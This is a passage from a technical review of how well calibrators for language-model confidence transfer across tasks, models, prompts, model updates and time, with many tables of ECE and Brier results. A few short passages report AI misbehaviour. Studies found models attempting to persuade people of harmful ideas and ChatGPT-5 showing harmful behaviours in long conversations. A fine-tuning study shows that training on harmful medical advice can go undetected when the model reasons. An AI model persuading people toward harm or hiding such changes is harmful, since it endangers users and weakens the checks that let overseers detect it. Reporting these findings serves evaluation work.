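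Reasoning can also make confidence worse. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after they solve a problem. Solving often helped, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472. The model's AUC also fell from 0.767 to 0.695, and a calibrator could not repair that drop.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee better calibration. In the proof-completion tasks of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12. Gemini 3, the second-best model at the tasks, had an ECE of 0.27.

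Calibration can also appear to improve only because models answer more questions correctly. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy in percentage points. When the exam first appeared, models had gaps above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much smaller gaps than their predecessors. The model that now leads the table answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a gap of 39 points. But a model that always stated 95% confidence would show a similar drop, from a gap of 85 points at 10% accuracy to 40 points at 55%.

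The exam also exaggerates overconfidence, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. Even so, the gap varies widely among models of similar ability. Two models on the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but gaps of 20 and 51 points.

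## Does a confidence calibrator work on other tasks, prompts and models?

A company may have graded answers for one task and need confidence scores for another, or it may switch to a different model. Several research teams have therefore fitted a calibrator in one setting and applied it unchanged in another. Some of these calibrators removed much of the error, while others made the scores far worse.

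### From easy problems to hard ones, and back

Ma and colleagues moved calibrators between GSM8K and the harder GSMHard for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows the ECE of the answer-token confidence. The last column shows the ECE after isotonic regression fitted on the same problem set it is tested on.

| Fitted on | Used on | Raw | Isotonic | Temperature | Isotonic, right set |
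|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |

Calibrators fitted on easy problems helped on hard ones, although most of the error remained. In the other direction, Llama's ECE more than doubled.

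This asymmetry is what we should expect when the raw scores hardly vary. Suppose every raw confidence is 100%, so that a calibrator can only replace it with the accuracy on the fitting problems, A. If the accuracy on the new problems is B, the ECE is 1 − B before the correction and |A − B| after it. When the new problems are harder, A − B is always smaller than 1 − B, so the correction helps. When they are easier, it helps only if

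B − A < 1 − B, or A > 2B − 1

Llama answered 82.4% of GSM8K correctly, so a calibrator fitted on a harder set would help there only if Llama's accuracy on that harder set was above 65%. Its accuracy on GSMHard was 35%, so a calibrator fitted on GSMHard overshoots on GSM8K, as Liu found with ad clicks.

The formula predicts an ECE of 0.47 for Llama in both directions, and the actual values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. For Qwen it predicts 0.24, which is roughly right except that the temperature fitted on GSMHard slightly improved calibration on GSM8K. That temperature had removed only a little over half of the error on GSMHard. Dividing by a temperature also lowers a very sharp prediction less than a flatter one, so it may have left Qwen's answers to easy problems almost unchanged.

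### From one model to another

The results were more extreme when Ma and colleagues kept the problem set and changed the model.

| Fitted on | Used on | Raw | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

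The worst ECE, 0.824, equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K. An ECE that high is possible only if the corrected confidence was close to zero for nearly every answer. The Brier score of 0.815 supports this, because the Brier score would equal the accuracy if every confidence were exactly zero.

Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in difficulty and in the models' score distributions. The more detailed mechanism described here is an inference. With only two options, no temperature can move a confidence of 99% below 50%, so the temperature probably acted on the model's whole vocabulary, which for Llama is about 128,000 tokens. The best temperature on GSM8K was 1.82 for Llama and 3.90 for Qwen. If the logit of Llama's chosen token were 25 higher than that of every other token, its probability would be almost 100%. A temperature of 1.82 would lower it to 88%, but a temperature of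 3.90 would lower it to 0.5%, because there are so many other tokens. If the gap were 60, as it might be for a model with sharper logits, a temperature of 3.90 would still leave 97%. In the reverse transfer, Llama's lower temperatures hardly changed Qwen's confidence, which fits this explanation.

Isotonic regression failed differently. Its result on GSM8K is what Llama would get if every answer had a confidence of 20%. The ECE would be 0.824 − 0.2 = 0.624, and the Brier score would be 0.534, which is also the reported value. Nearly all of Qwen's raw scores were at the maximum, so Llama's slightly lower scores probably all fell on the lowest step of the fitted function.

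When Ma and colleagues applied the same calibrator to Llama on GSMHard, it again gave every answer 20%. It contained no useful information about Llama. The ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.150 only because 35% of the answers were correct, and 20% happened to be closer to that than the raw confidence of 97% was.

The large improvement in the last row of the table may be partly luck too. On GSM8K, the same calibrator raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.345. It probably gave Llama's answers an average confidence a little below 50% on both datasets, although Llama's accuracy differed by 47 percentage points between them.

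Transfer is easier between closely related models. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved a separately trained calibrator between versions of a model from different stages of its training. The ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and the AUC between 0.869 and 0.893. The calibrator was less reliable on later versions of a model trained to reason about its own confidence, perhaps because that training changed the model's internal representations more.

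### Datasets that err in the same direction

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had more success moving calibrators between datasets. They tested five open models on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They fitted Platt scaling on 30% of one dataset and applied it to another. A language model then rewrote each answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and three models rated how confident the new text sounded.

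On average across models, the ECE of these ratings fell for all six pairs of different datasets with each of the three signals Yeh's team tried: how confident the original answer sounded, its token probabilities, and the agreement among 20 sampled answers. The reductions ranged from 12% to 62%.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a correction transfers between two datasets if a model's confidence is off in the same direction on both. The models were overconfident on all three datasets, so a calibrator that lowered confidence on one also moved it in the right direction on the others.

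Errors in the same direction are not enough for a calibrator to transfer well, because their size also matters. Llama was overconfident on both GSM8K and GSMHard, but its overconfidence was almost four times as large on GSMHard. For token probabilities, average confidence exceeded accuracy by similar amounts on MMLU (22.5 percentage points), SQuAD (27.8) and TruthfulQA (22.9), so a correction fitted on one dataset was never much larger than another needed. Yeh's team also found that transferred calibrators came closest to locally fitted ones when the two datasets had similar errors.

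Some transferred calibrators beat those fitted on the target dataset. With token probabilities, a calibrator from SQuAD reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA by 61%, compared with 42% for one fitted on TruthfulQA. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a calibrator can't learn enough from a dataset with little overconfidence. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the models were almost as overconfident on TruthfulQA as on SQuAD.

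The rewriting may have contributed. When Yeh's team used agreement among samples, locally fitted Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of the numbers to 0.060, but the ECE of the rewritten text was about 0.15. If the text still sounded too confident, a calibrator that corrected too strongly would have had an advantage.

Transfer also depends on the kind of question. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), corrections learned on one set of factual questions reduced the ECE on another by 13.9 percentage points on average, less than local fitting did. The corrections transferred fairly well between TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SciQ (science questions), but less well to or from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things.

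### New prompts and new mixes of questions

A company may need only a rule for when to show or withhold an answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested such rules on multiple-choice questions. The model answers if the probability of its chosen option is above a cut-off. They used the lowest cut-off that kept a 95% upper bound on the error rate of the given answers at or below 10%.

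On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B answered 87% of questions at the cut-off, with an error rate of 7.3%. Putting the prompt in formal academic language raised the error rate only to 7.8%, but asking the model to reason first raised it to 20.3%, twice the limit. Fitting a new cut-off on answers to the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%.

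According to Salem and colleagues, the reasoning prompt made the model spread its probability more evenly. This would explain why it answered fewer questions at the old cut-off, but would not fully explain why so many of the answers it gave were wrong. Either many more answers had probabilities just above the cut-off, or answers with the same probability as before were now less accurate. The second possibility would violate stable conditional calibration, which a calibrator requires.

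Cut-offs fitted on harder questions were too cautious, much as Llama's GSMHard calibrator was on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of ARC questions with a cut-off fitted on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and 70% with one fitted on 500 ARC questions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro cut-off.

A small number of new labels made a large difference. With 50 labelled ARC questions and no other data, Llama answered 28%, and with 100 it answered 56%. With 25 it answered nothing, and no model could have done better under this rule. Even if all 25 answers are right, the upper bound on the error rate is

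1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

which is above the limit. At least 29 answers without an error are necessary. Adding the old data did not help once there were enough new labels: with 500 ARC questions and the MMLU-Pro data together, Llama answered only 42%.

In another test, the models answered no TriviaQA questions when given a cut-off from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Salem and colleagues conclude that the two sets are incompatible, but the models also answered none with cut-offs fitted on TriviaQA itself, so the transfer can't have been the only problem.

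A cut-off can become unreliable when the mix of easy and hard questions changes, even within one dataset. Salem's team fitted a cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate for Qwen3-4B exceeded 10% in 47% of resamples. With a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty, it never exceeded 10%. The team had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of resamples with the single cut-off and in 2% with the separate ones.

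### Training the model instead

A developer with access to the model's weights can train it to be calibrated instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence both before reasoning and after answering. The reward for each number was

1 − (stated confidence − target)²

Before reasoning, the target was the share of the model's sampled attempts at the question that were correct. After answering, it was 1 if that answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

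The training used only maths problems. The team then tested the confidence stated after each answer on three other question sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions, of which the models answered only about 5% correctly). The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test set | ECE before calibration training | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.208 | 0.028 |
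| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 |

Much of the improvement transferred, although ECE was still three to eleven times as high on the new sets as on maths. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE improved slightly on maths, to 0.024, but was 0.529 on SimpleQA. The swap worsened ECE on all three new sets for both models, so a good result on the training task is weak evidence of transfer.

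Finlay's team compared their method with other training methods, but not with a calibrator fitted after training. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own training method, CALM, with such a calibrator. CALM fine-tunes a model on its usual task while adjusting the training loss so that the model spreads its probability more evenly. They tested it on multiple-choice questions after training on either similar questions or Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows the ECE for four models.

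| | Llama | Vicuna | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature, other data | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| CALM, other data | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Temperature, similar data | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| CALM, similar data | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |

Temperature scaling was better for all four models when the fitting data were similar to the test questions. With other data, it made two of the four worse, and CALM was better for three.

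CALM has drawbacks that temperature scaling doesn't. Training on Alpaca lowered Mistral's accuracy on the test questions from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama's average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell by 5.8 percentage points. Results for both models also varied considerably between training runs. CALM encourages less concentrated predictions, so it suits overconfident models and would be the wrong correction for underconfident ones.

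Jin and colleagues also tried CALM on free-form answers. They trained it on PopQA, tested it on TriviaQA, and measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. The average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067, but most of the improvement came from two of the four models, and the comparison did not include temperature scaling.

### What separates the successes from the failures

How well a calibrator transfers depends largely on whether the confidence score changes when the questions get harder. Finlay and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence only before reasoning, using a simplified version of an earlier method, CoCA. At 30 billion parameters, its ECE on maths was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022. But its AUC was 0.508, compared with CALIBER's 0.797, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the accuracy gap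 is how far the model's accuracy fell below its accuracy on maths.

| Test set | CoCA: accuracy gap | CoCA: ECE | CALIBER: accuracy gap | CALIBER: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.207 | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.399 |

The CoCA model's ECE was close to the accuracy gap on every set, as we would expect if the model stated nearly the same confidence on all of them. CALIBER's confidence fell as the questions became harder, so its ECE was much smaller than the gap. The same reasoning explains why calibrators for saturated token probabilities transferred badly between GSM8K and GSMHard.

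A confidence score can reflect difficulty and still miss something that differs between tasks or prompts. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from Qwen3-8B's answers about computer security. Among answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the model looked well calibrated. But of these answers, 50.0% were right when the written reasoning covered several plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

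A calibrator would become inaccurate here if the mix of answers changed, as in the example of salaried and self-employed borrowers. If a new prompt or a harder task raised the share of answers with several plausible options from about 39% to 70%, accuracy at the same confidence would fall to about 62%.

Fedorova and colleagues therefore correct the score separately for features of the reasoning such as whether the model expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim. Adding these corrections to those for each topic reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four datasets. Even without topic information, they calibrated scores within topics better than a single map did. This suggests that some differences between topics come from how the model reasons, which a calibrator can also take into account on a new topic.

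*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains one calibrator on three language models and ten datasets so that it can work with new combinations of model and task. The calibrator adjusts confidence according to which earlier questions in the sequence the model got right, rather than applying a fixed map, so it still needs a few graded answers from the new task.

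## What changes once a language model is in use?

The tests in the previous section deliberately changed the task, the prompt or the model. Once a language model is in use, similar changes happen unplanned as users send different prompts, the provider updates the model, conversations grow longer and facts change. Researchers have studied all four changes, but most measured the model's answers or behaviour, not whether an old calibrator still worked.

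### Users send different prompts

A change in what users ask is usually covariate shift, which harms a calibrator only if it changes the mix of prompts that get the same confidence. The overall mix of prompts changes a lot in practice. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built 192 pairs of training and test sets from WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The test prompts came from a later period in 64 pairs, from a different group of users in 56 and from a different place in 72. They grouped users by how early they had joined and how many prompts they sent per day.

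Seegmiller and Preum scored the similarity of the prompts from 0 to 1. Random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96, while the average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format. Language may explain part of the difference between places. The study was meant to include only English prompts, but one of the examples from Paris is in French.

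They then fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each training set. They compared each of these models with one fine-tuned on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 100 test prompts and chose a winner or declared a tie.

| What differed from the test prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
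|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The mismatched model lost an average of 73% of comparisons. This figure does not measure a fall in accuracy, because a model can lose a comparison for giving a less clear answer even if both answers are correct.

The loss rate was twice as high between user groups as between periods, even though prompts differed less between user groups. One reason may be that the rival models in the time comparisons also trained on prompts from the earlier months, so the two models in each comparison had more in common. Within the time comparisons, though, longer gaps came with less similar prompts and higher loss rates.

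Seegmiller and Preum did not measure confidence, but other studies have found that calibration differs between kinds of questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that, in a forecasting test, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had higher expected calibration errors on entertainment and technology. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the statistical database DBnomics. A single calibrator fitted mostly on Polymarket questions would make the underconfidence on DBnomics questions worse.

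That system can use a version of Platt scaling with a separate constant δₛ for each source s:

q = σ(a·z + b + δₛ)

This handles a change in the mix of known sources, but each source needs its own resolved questions.

### The provider changes the model

A model update can change the answers, their accuracy and the confidence scores all at once, even if the questions stay the same, so it does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of shift. A bank that changes its scoring method can rescore past borrowers because it already knows who defaulted, but a company that switches models must also grade the answers again because the new model gives different ones.

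In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. If a calibrator had given every answer a confidence of 84%, its ECE would have risen from zero to 0.33. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, so a correction for one model's update would have been wrong for the other.

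Later updates also changed behaviour. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether models try to persuade people of harmful ideas. During the design of the test, Google replaced the version of Gemini behind its service twice. In some of the most extreme categories, the rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower in the latest version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but they got similar results for GPT-4o, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation.

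*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Zewen Liu, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 that is harder to interpret. An AI agent chose among 11 prompt styles, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers, and the agent used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how much training on one type of task changed the agent's later preferences on another, counting values above 0.5 as a strong effect. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May but was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The GPT-4o endpoint name, which includes a specific version's date, had not changed.

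Zewen Liu infers that OpenAI had silently updated the model, but some evidence suggests another cause. Both batches were run on GPT-4o through an intermediary service, and a rerun through a different service on June 27 showed a strong effect again. Eight results of exactly zero are also suspicious because the agent chose styles at random, so its preferences should have varied at least slightly. In a separate GPT-4o test, which Liu excluded as a data artefact, the agent formed no preferences and accuracy was zero. A technical fault could explain both that result and the eight zeros.

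This is only one case, and it concerns an evaluator's preferences, not the calibration of its confidence. It still matters when a language model grades the answers used to fit a calibrator, because a change in the grader changes which answers count as correct.

Two tests of an unchanged model can also give different results by chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore first compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues found the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, which is small compared with a fall of 33 percentage points in accuracy.

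A test can also miss a change if it uses only one setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even if three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan did not measure confidence. But companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a calibrator needs checking in the setting users will get.

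### A conversation grows longer

In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its input. If an analyst fits the calibrator only on single questions, the data contain no inputs of this kind, so reweighting them can't correct for the covariate shift. Confidence might well rise, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers that the conversation presented as their own.

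*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested three frontier models for calibration drift. Each model answered 15 questions, each followed by four follow-ups that added no information, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" For comparison, each model also answered each question five times, each time in a new chat.

| Model | Change in confidence, turn 1 to 5 | ECE, turn 1 | ECE, turn 5 | ECE, first and fifth new chats |
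|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.292, 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 points | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.327, 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 points | 0.355 | 0.629 | 0.354, 0.144 |

Only Claude's confidence changed by a statistically significant amount, mainly on open-ended questions, where its average fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2's expected calibration error nearly doubled although its confidence hardly changed, so its measured accuracy probably fell. With 15 questions, about four more wrong answers would produce the whole increase.

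The results from the new chats cast doubt on the ECE values. A model does not remember earlier chats, so its ECE should change only by chance from the first chat to the fifth. Harshavardhan interprets Gemini's drop from 0.327 to 0.005 as a natural improvement that a long conversation prevents, but a problem with the grading or the small sample is a more likely explanation. A third of the questions also had no single correct answer, which makes accuracy hard to define. The experiment did not include a calibrator, so it does not show how well one fitted on first answers would work at turn 5.

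### Facts change after training

Changed facts cause concept drift. Suppose a calibrator correctly assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers, and a year later one in ten of the correct answers is out of date. Accuracy falls to 81%, but a model that has not been updated and cannot search the web still gives the same answers with the same confidence.

The questions and scores look exactly as they did before, so a method that uses only new scores, such as the EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues, would not detect the change. To detect it, someone has to check the answers against current facts.

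Studies of confidence tend to avoid this problem by using questions with stable answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. It also limits its conclusions to the model versions it tested and the dates of those tests, because updates may alter calibration.

Forecasting questions are the closest match to loans because the model gives a probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and the outcome is unknown until later. An analyst can fit a calibrator on questions that have already resolved and test it on later ones. Few studies have done this with language models, and those that have cover much shorter periods than the studies of loans and surgery.

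### Forecasts of later events

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most resembles a back-test of loans. They asked seven models for the probabilities of events on Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested them on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. All the test events happened after the models' training data ended.

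| Model | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | Brier, raw | Brier, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.174 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.158 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.185 | 0.141 |
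| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.064 | 0.170 | 0.140 |

Isotonic regression reduced every model's expected calibration error by 48% to 69%, and Platt scaling reduced it by 29% to 67%. These results are encouraging, but they come from only one split of the data over a few months.

Most of the recalibrated forecasts were still not very useful. Only about 17% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 17% would have had a Brier score of about 0.141. All seven models did worse than that before recalibration, and after isotonic regression only Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly better. The average human forecast had a higher ECE (0.055) than Claude's recalibrated forecasts but a much better Brier score (0.061).

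As with loans and clicks, recalibration was less reliable when the original error was small. For a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained for forecasting, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.046 to 0.061, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.037.

The calibrators increased expected calibration error (ECE) on questions from another prediction market, Kalshi, that resolved after August 2025. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Qwen3-8B's ECE rose from 0.116 to 0.146 with Platt scaling and to 0.152 with isotonic regression. More than half of the Kalshi questions were about finance, while more than half of the original questions were about politics.

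A different base rate probably contributed. If we count a forecast as correct when it is on the right side of 50%, Qwen3-32B with Platt scaling was correct on 82.7% of the original test questions, about the same as always predicting that the event would not happen. On Kalshi questions, it was correct on 59.6%. This suggests that events happened more often on Kalshi and that the calibrators therefore made the probabilities too low.

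Dai and colleagues also trained a small language model as a calibrator. It reads the question as well as the original forecast, so it can correct the same probability differently for different questions. On Kalshi it reduced ECE to 0.059 for Qwen3-32B and 0.061 for Qwen3-8B. But it had also learned from 7,824 older questions and from human forecasts, so reading the question may not be the only reason it did better.

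A correction borrowed from another system can be wrong too. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a fixed version of Platt scaling from earlier work, which multiplies all log-odds by √3. This turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, on the assumption that language models' forecasts stay too close to 50%. The correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The models that Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident, so the same correction would probably have made them worse.

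A realistic test also has to fit the calibrator only on outcomes that were known when each forecast was made. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) did this for 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* They combined forecasts from four language models with forecasts from markets, human crowds or statistical models, then calibrated the result with isotonic regression. The yearly loan test by Rahman and Tabassum lacked this restriction.

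Isotonic regression and limiting the forecasts to between 0 and 1 together reduced the Brier score from 0.0741 to 0.0732. The final forecasts were 3.35% better than the recalibrated external forecasts alone. On 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size, but its confidence interval included zero. Because the calibrator corrected forecasts that combined different sources, the results are only indirect evidence about language models' own probabilities.

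### Financial news

Stock prices also give a clear outcome soon after each prediction. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, gave open models news headlines about large companies and asked whether each stock would rise or fall the next day, and with what confidence. They fitted calibrators on 2021 data and tested them on 2022 and 2023. Recalibration brought confidence closer to actual accuracy, but the scores still hardly distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

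They also tested how recalibration affects a system that bets more when confidence is higher. For each stock, the size of the bet was proportional to

max(0, 2·confidence − 1)

If the calibrator lowers a confidence of 75% to 55%, the bet shrinks by four fifths, from 0.5 to 0.1. The system also multiplied all bets by a scale chosen to reach a target level of risk. Singh and Rezaeimanesh found that a scale fitted for one set of confidences could be badly wrong for another, in the clearest case producing 2.8 times the intended risk.

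With a separate scale fitted to the recalibrated confidences, the average return after a penalty for risk was 9.2 percentage points a year higher than with the original confidences and their own scale. The advantage fell to 1.6 points when both systems continually adjusted their bets to market volatility. It was also below 9.2 points when everything was refitted each year and tested on the next. A company that recalibrates therefore needs to check any rule it tuned to the old scores.

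A calibrator can also discard the language model's contribution entirely. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) asked GPT-5.6-luna to rate the importance of each day's headlines for US stocks from 0 to 100. The aim was to improve forecasts of the next day's market risk. For the probability of an unusually large price move, the formula was

log-odds of a large move = log-odds implied by option prices + a + b·(importance − 50)/25

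Mohanty fitted a and b on 250 days in 2022, requiring b to be zero or positive because important news should not reduce risk. The best value of b was zero for both stock funds in the study, as was the equivalent parameter in two other forecasts, which predicted the size of price swings. The 856 ratings Mohanty had already bought for 2023 to 2026 therefore could not affect any forecast. Only the constant a remained, so the method was reduced to intercept-only recalibration of the probability from option prices.

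Allowing b to be negative brought the ratings back into the four forecasts but improved none of them on later data. The ratings correlated weakly with the size of the next day's price moves, at about 0.14 for the main fund, but this fell to 0.06 after Mohanty accounted for option prices, probably because traders had already priced in most of the news.

This test used importance ratings, which are not probabilities, so it did not test stated confidence. But the same thing can happen when a calibrator replaces saturated confidence scores with the average accuracy. Mohanty recommends fitting the calibrator first, then checking whether different scores would change its output before obtaining more scores.

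## Which credit methods transfer to language-model confidence?

Platt scaling and isotonic regression transfer best, as long as they are fitted to graded answers from the current model, prompt and task. Lenders use intercept-only recalibration, the base-rate correction and AUC matching when they need default probabilities before they know who will default. A company that runs a language model can often grade a sample of recent answers right away, so it can use Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which assume less about what has changed. The base-rate correction is useful until graded answers are available, and AUC matching is of little use.

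| Method | What it needs | When a language model meets that need | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept-only recalibration | The new accuracy and an unchanged slope | Sometimes, after an earlier fit has set the slope | The average is right, but high and low scores are wrong in opposite directions |
| Base-rate correction | The new accuracy and label shift | Sometimes, when similar problems get harder | The average confidence misses the accuracy |
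| AUC matching | The new accuracy and an unchanged AUC | Rarely, because AUC varies by task | Confidence is too spread out or too bunched |
| Platt scaling | Graded answers from the current setting | Often, if the score is informative | The slope is near zero or negative |
| Isotonic regression | The same, and higher scores for better answers | Often, if the score is informative | One step covers most answers |
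| Separate calibrators | Graded answers of each type | For common types of prompt | Rare types get erratic corrections |

### Intercept-only recalibration

Adding one constant to every log-odds worked well for the LendingClub loans because the models' slopes had hardly changed. Language-model confidence usually needs a different slope as well. Ma and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to p(True), the true-or-false check, for five models on three sets of maths problems. The 15 slopes range from −0.30 to 0.79, so adding a constant, which leaves the slope at 1, would have been the wrong correction every time.

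For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the fitted calibrator turns a p(True) of 99% into 71% and a p(True) of 90% into 38%. A constant shift in log-odds that also turned 99% into 71% would turn 90% into 18%.

A constant is more useful for updating a Platt calibrator that the company has already fitted. If the slope is still right, the company needs only the new accuracy. Lenders can forecast next year's default rate, but nobody has a similar forecast of a model's accuracy on next month's prompts, so the company has to grade a sample. If the accuracy is 35%, 100 graded answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The company could use the same answers to refit the slope too, but with so few of them, a single constant is less likely to fit noise.

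Restoring the average can raise accuracy by an amount that overstates the improvement. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On new data the probe had an ECE of 0.81, and only 13.8% of its yes-or-no decisions were right at the old threshold. A threshold chosen on the new data raised this to 86.8%. Reversing every original decision would have given 86.2%, so the new threshold may have done little more than match the new base rate. Where the base rate had not changed, using labels for the same repair slightly reduced accuracy.

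### The base-rate correction

The base-rate correction also adds a constant, but it calculates the constant from the old and new accuracy, assuming label shift. The Platt parameters that Ma and colleagues published make it possible to test this assumption. Their calibrator for p(True) has a slope a and an intercept b. Under label shift, a stays the same and b moves with the accuracy:

new b − old b = log-odds of new accuracy − log-odds of old accuracy

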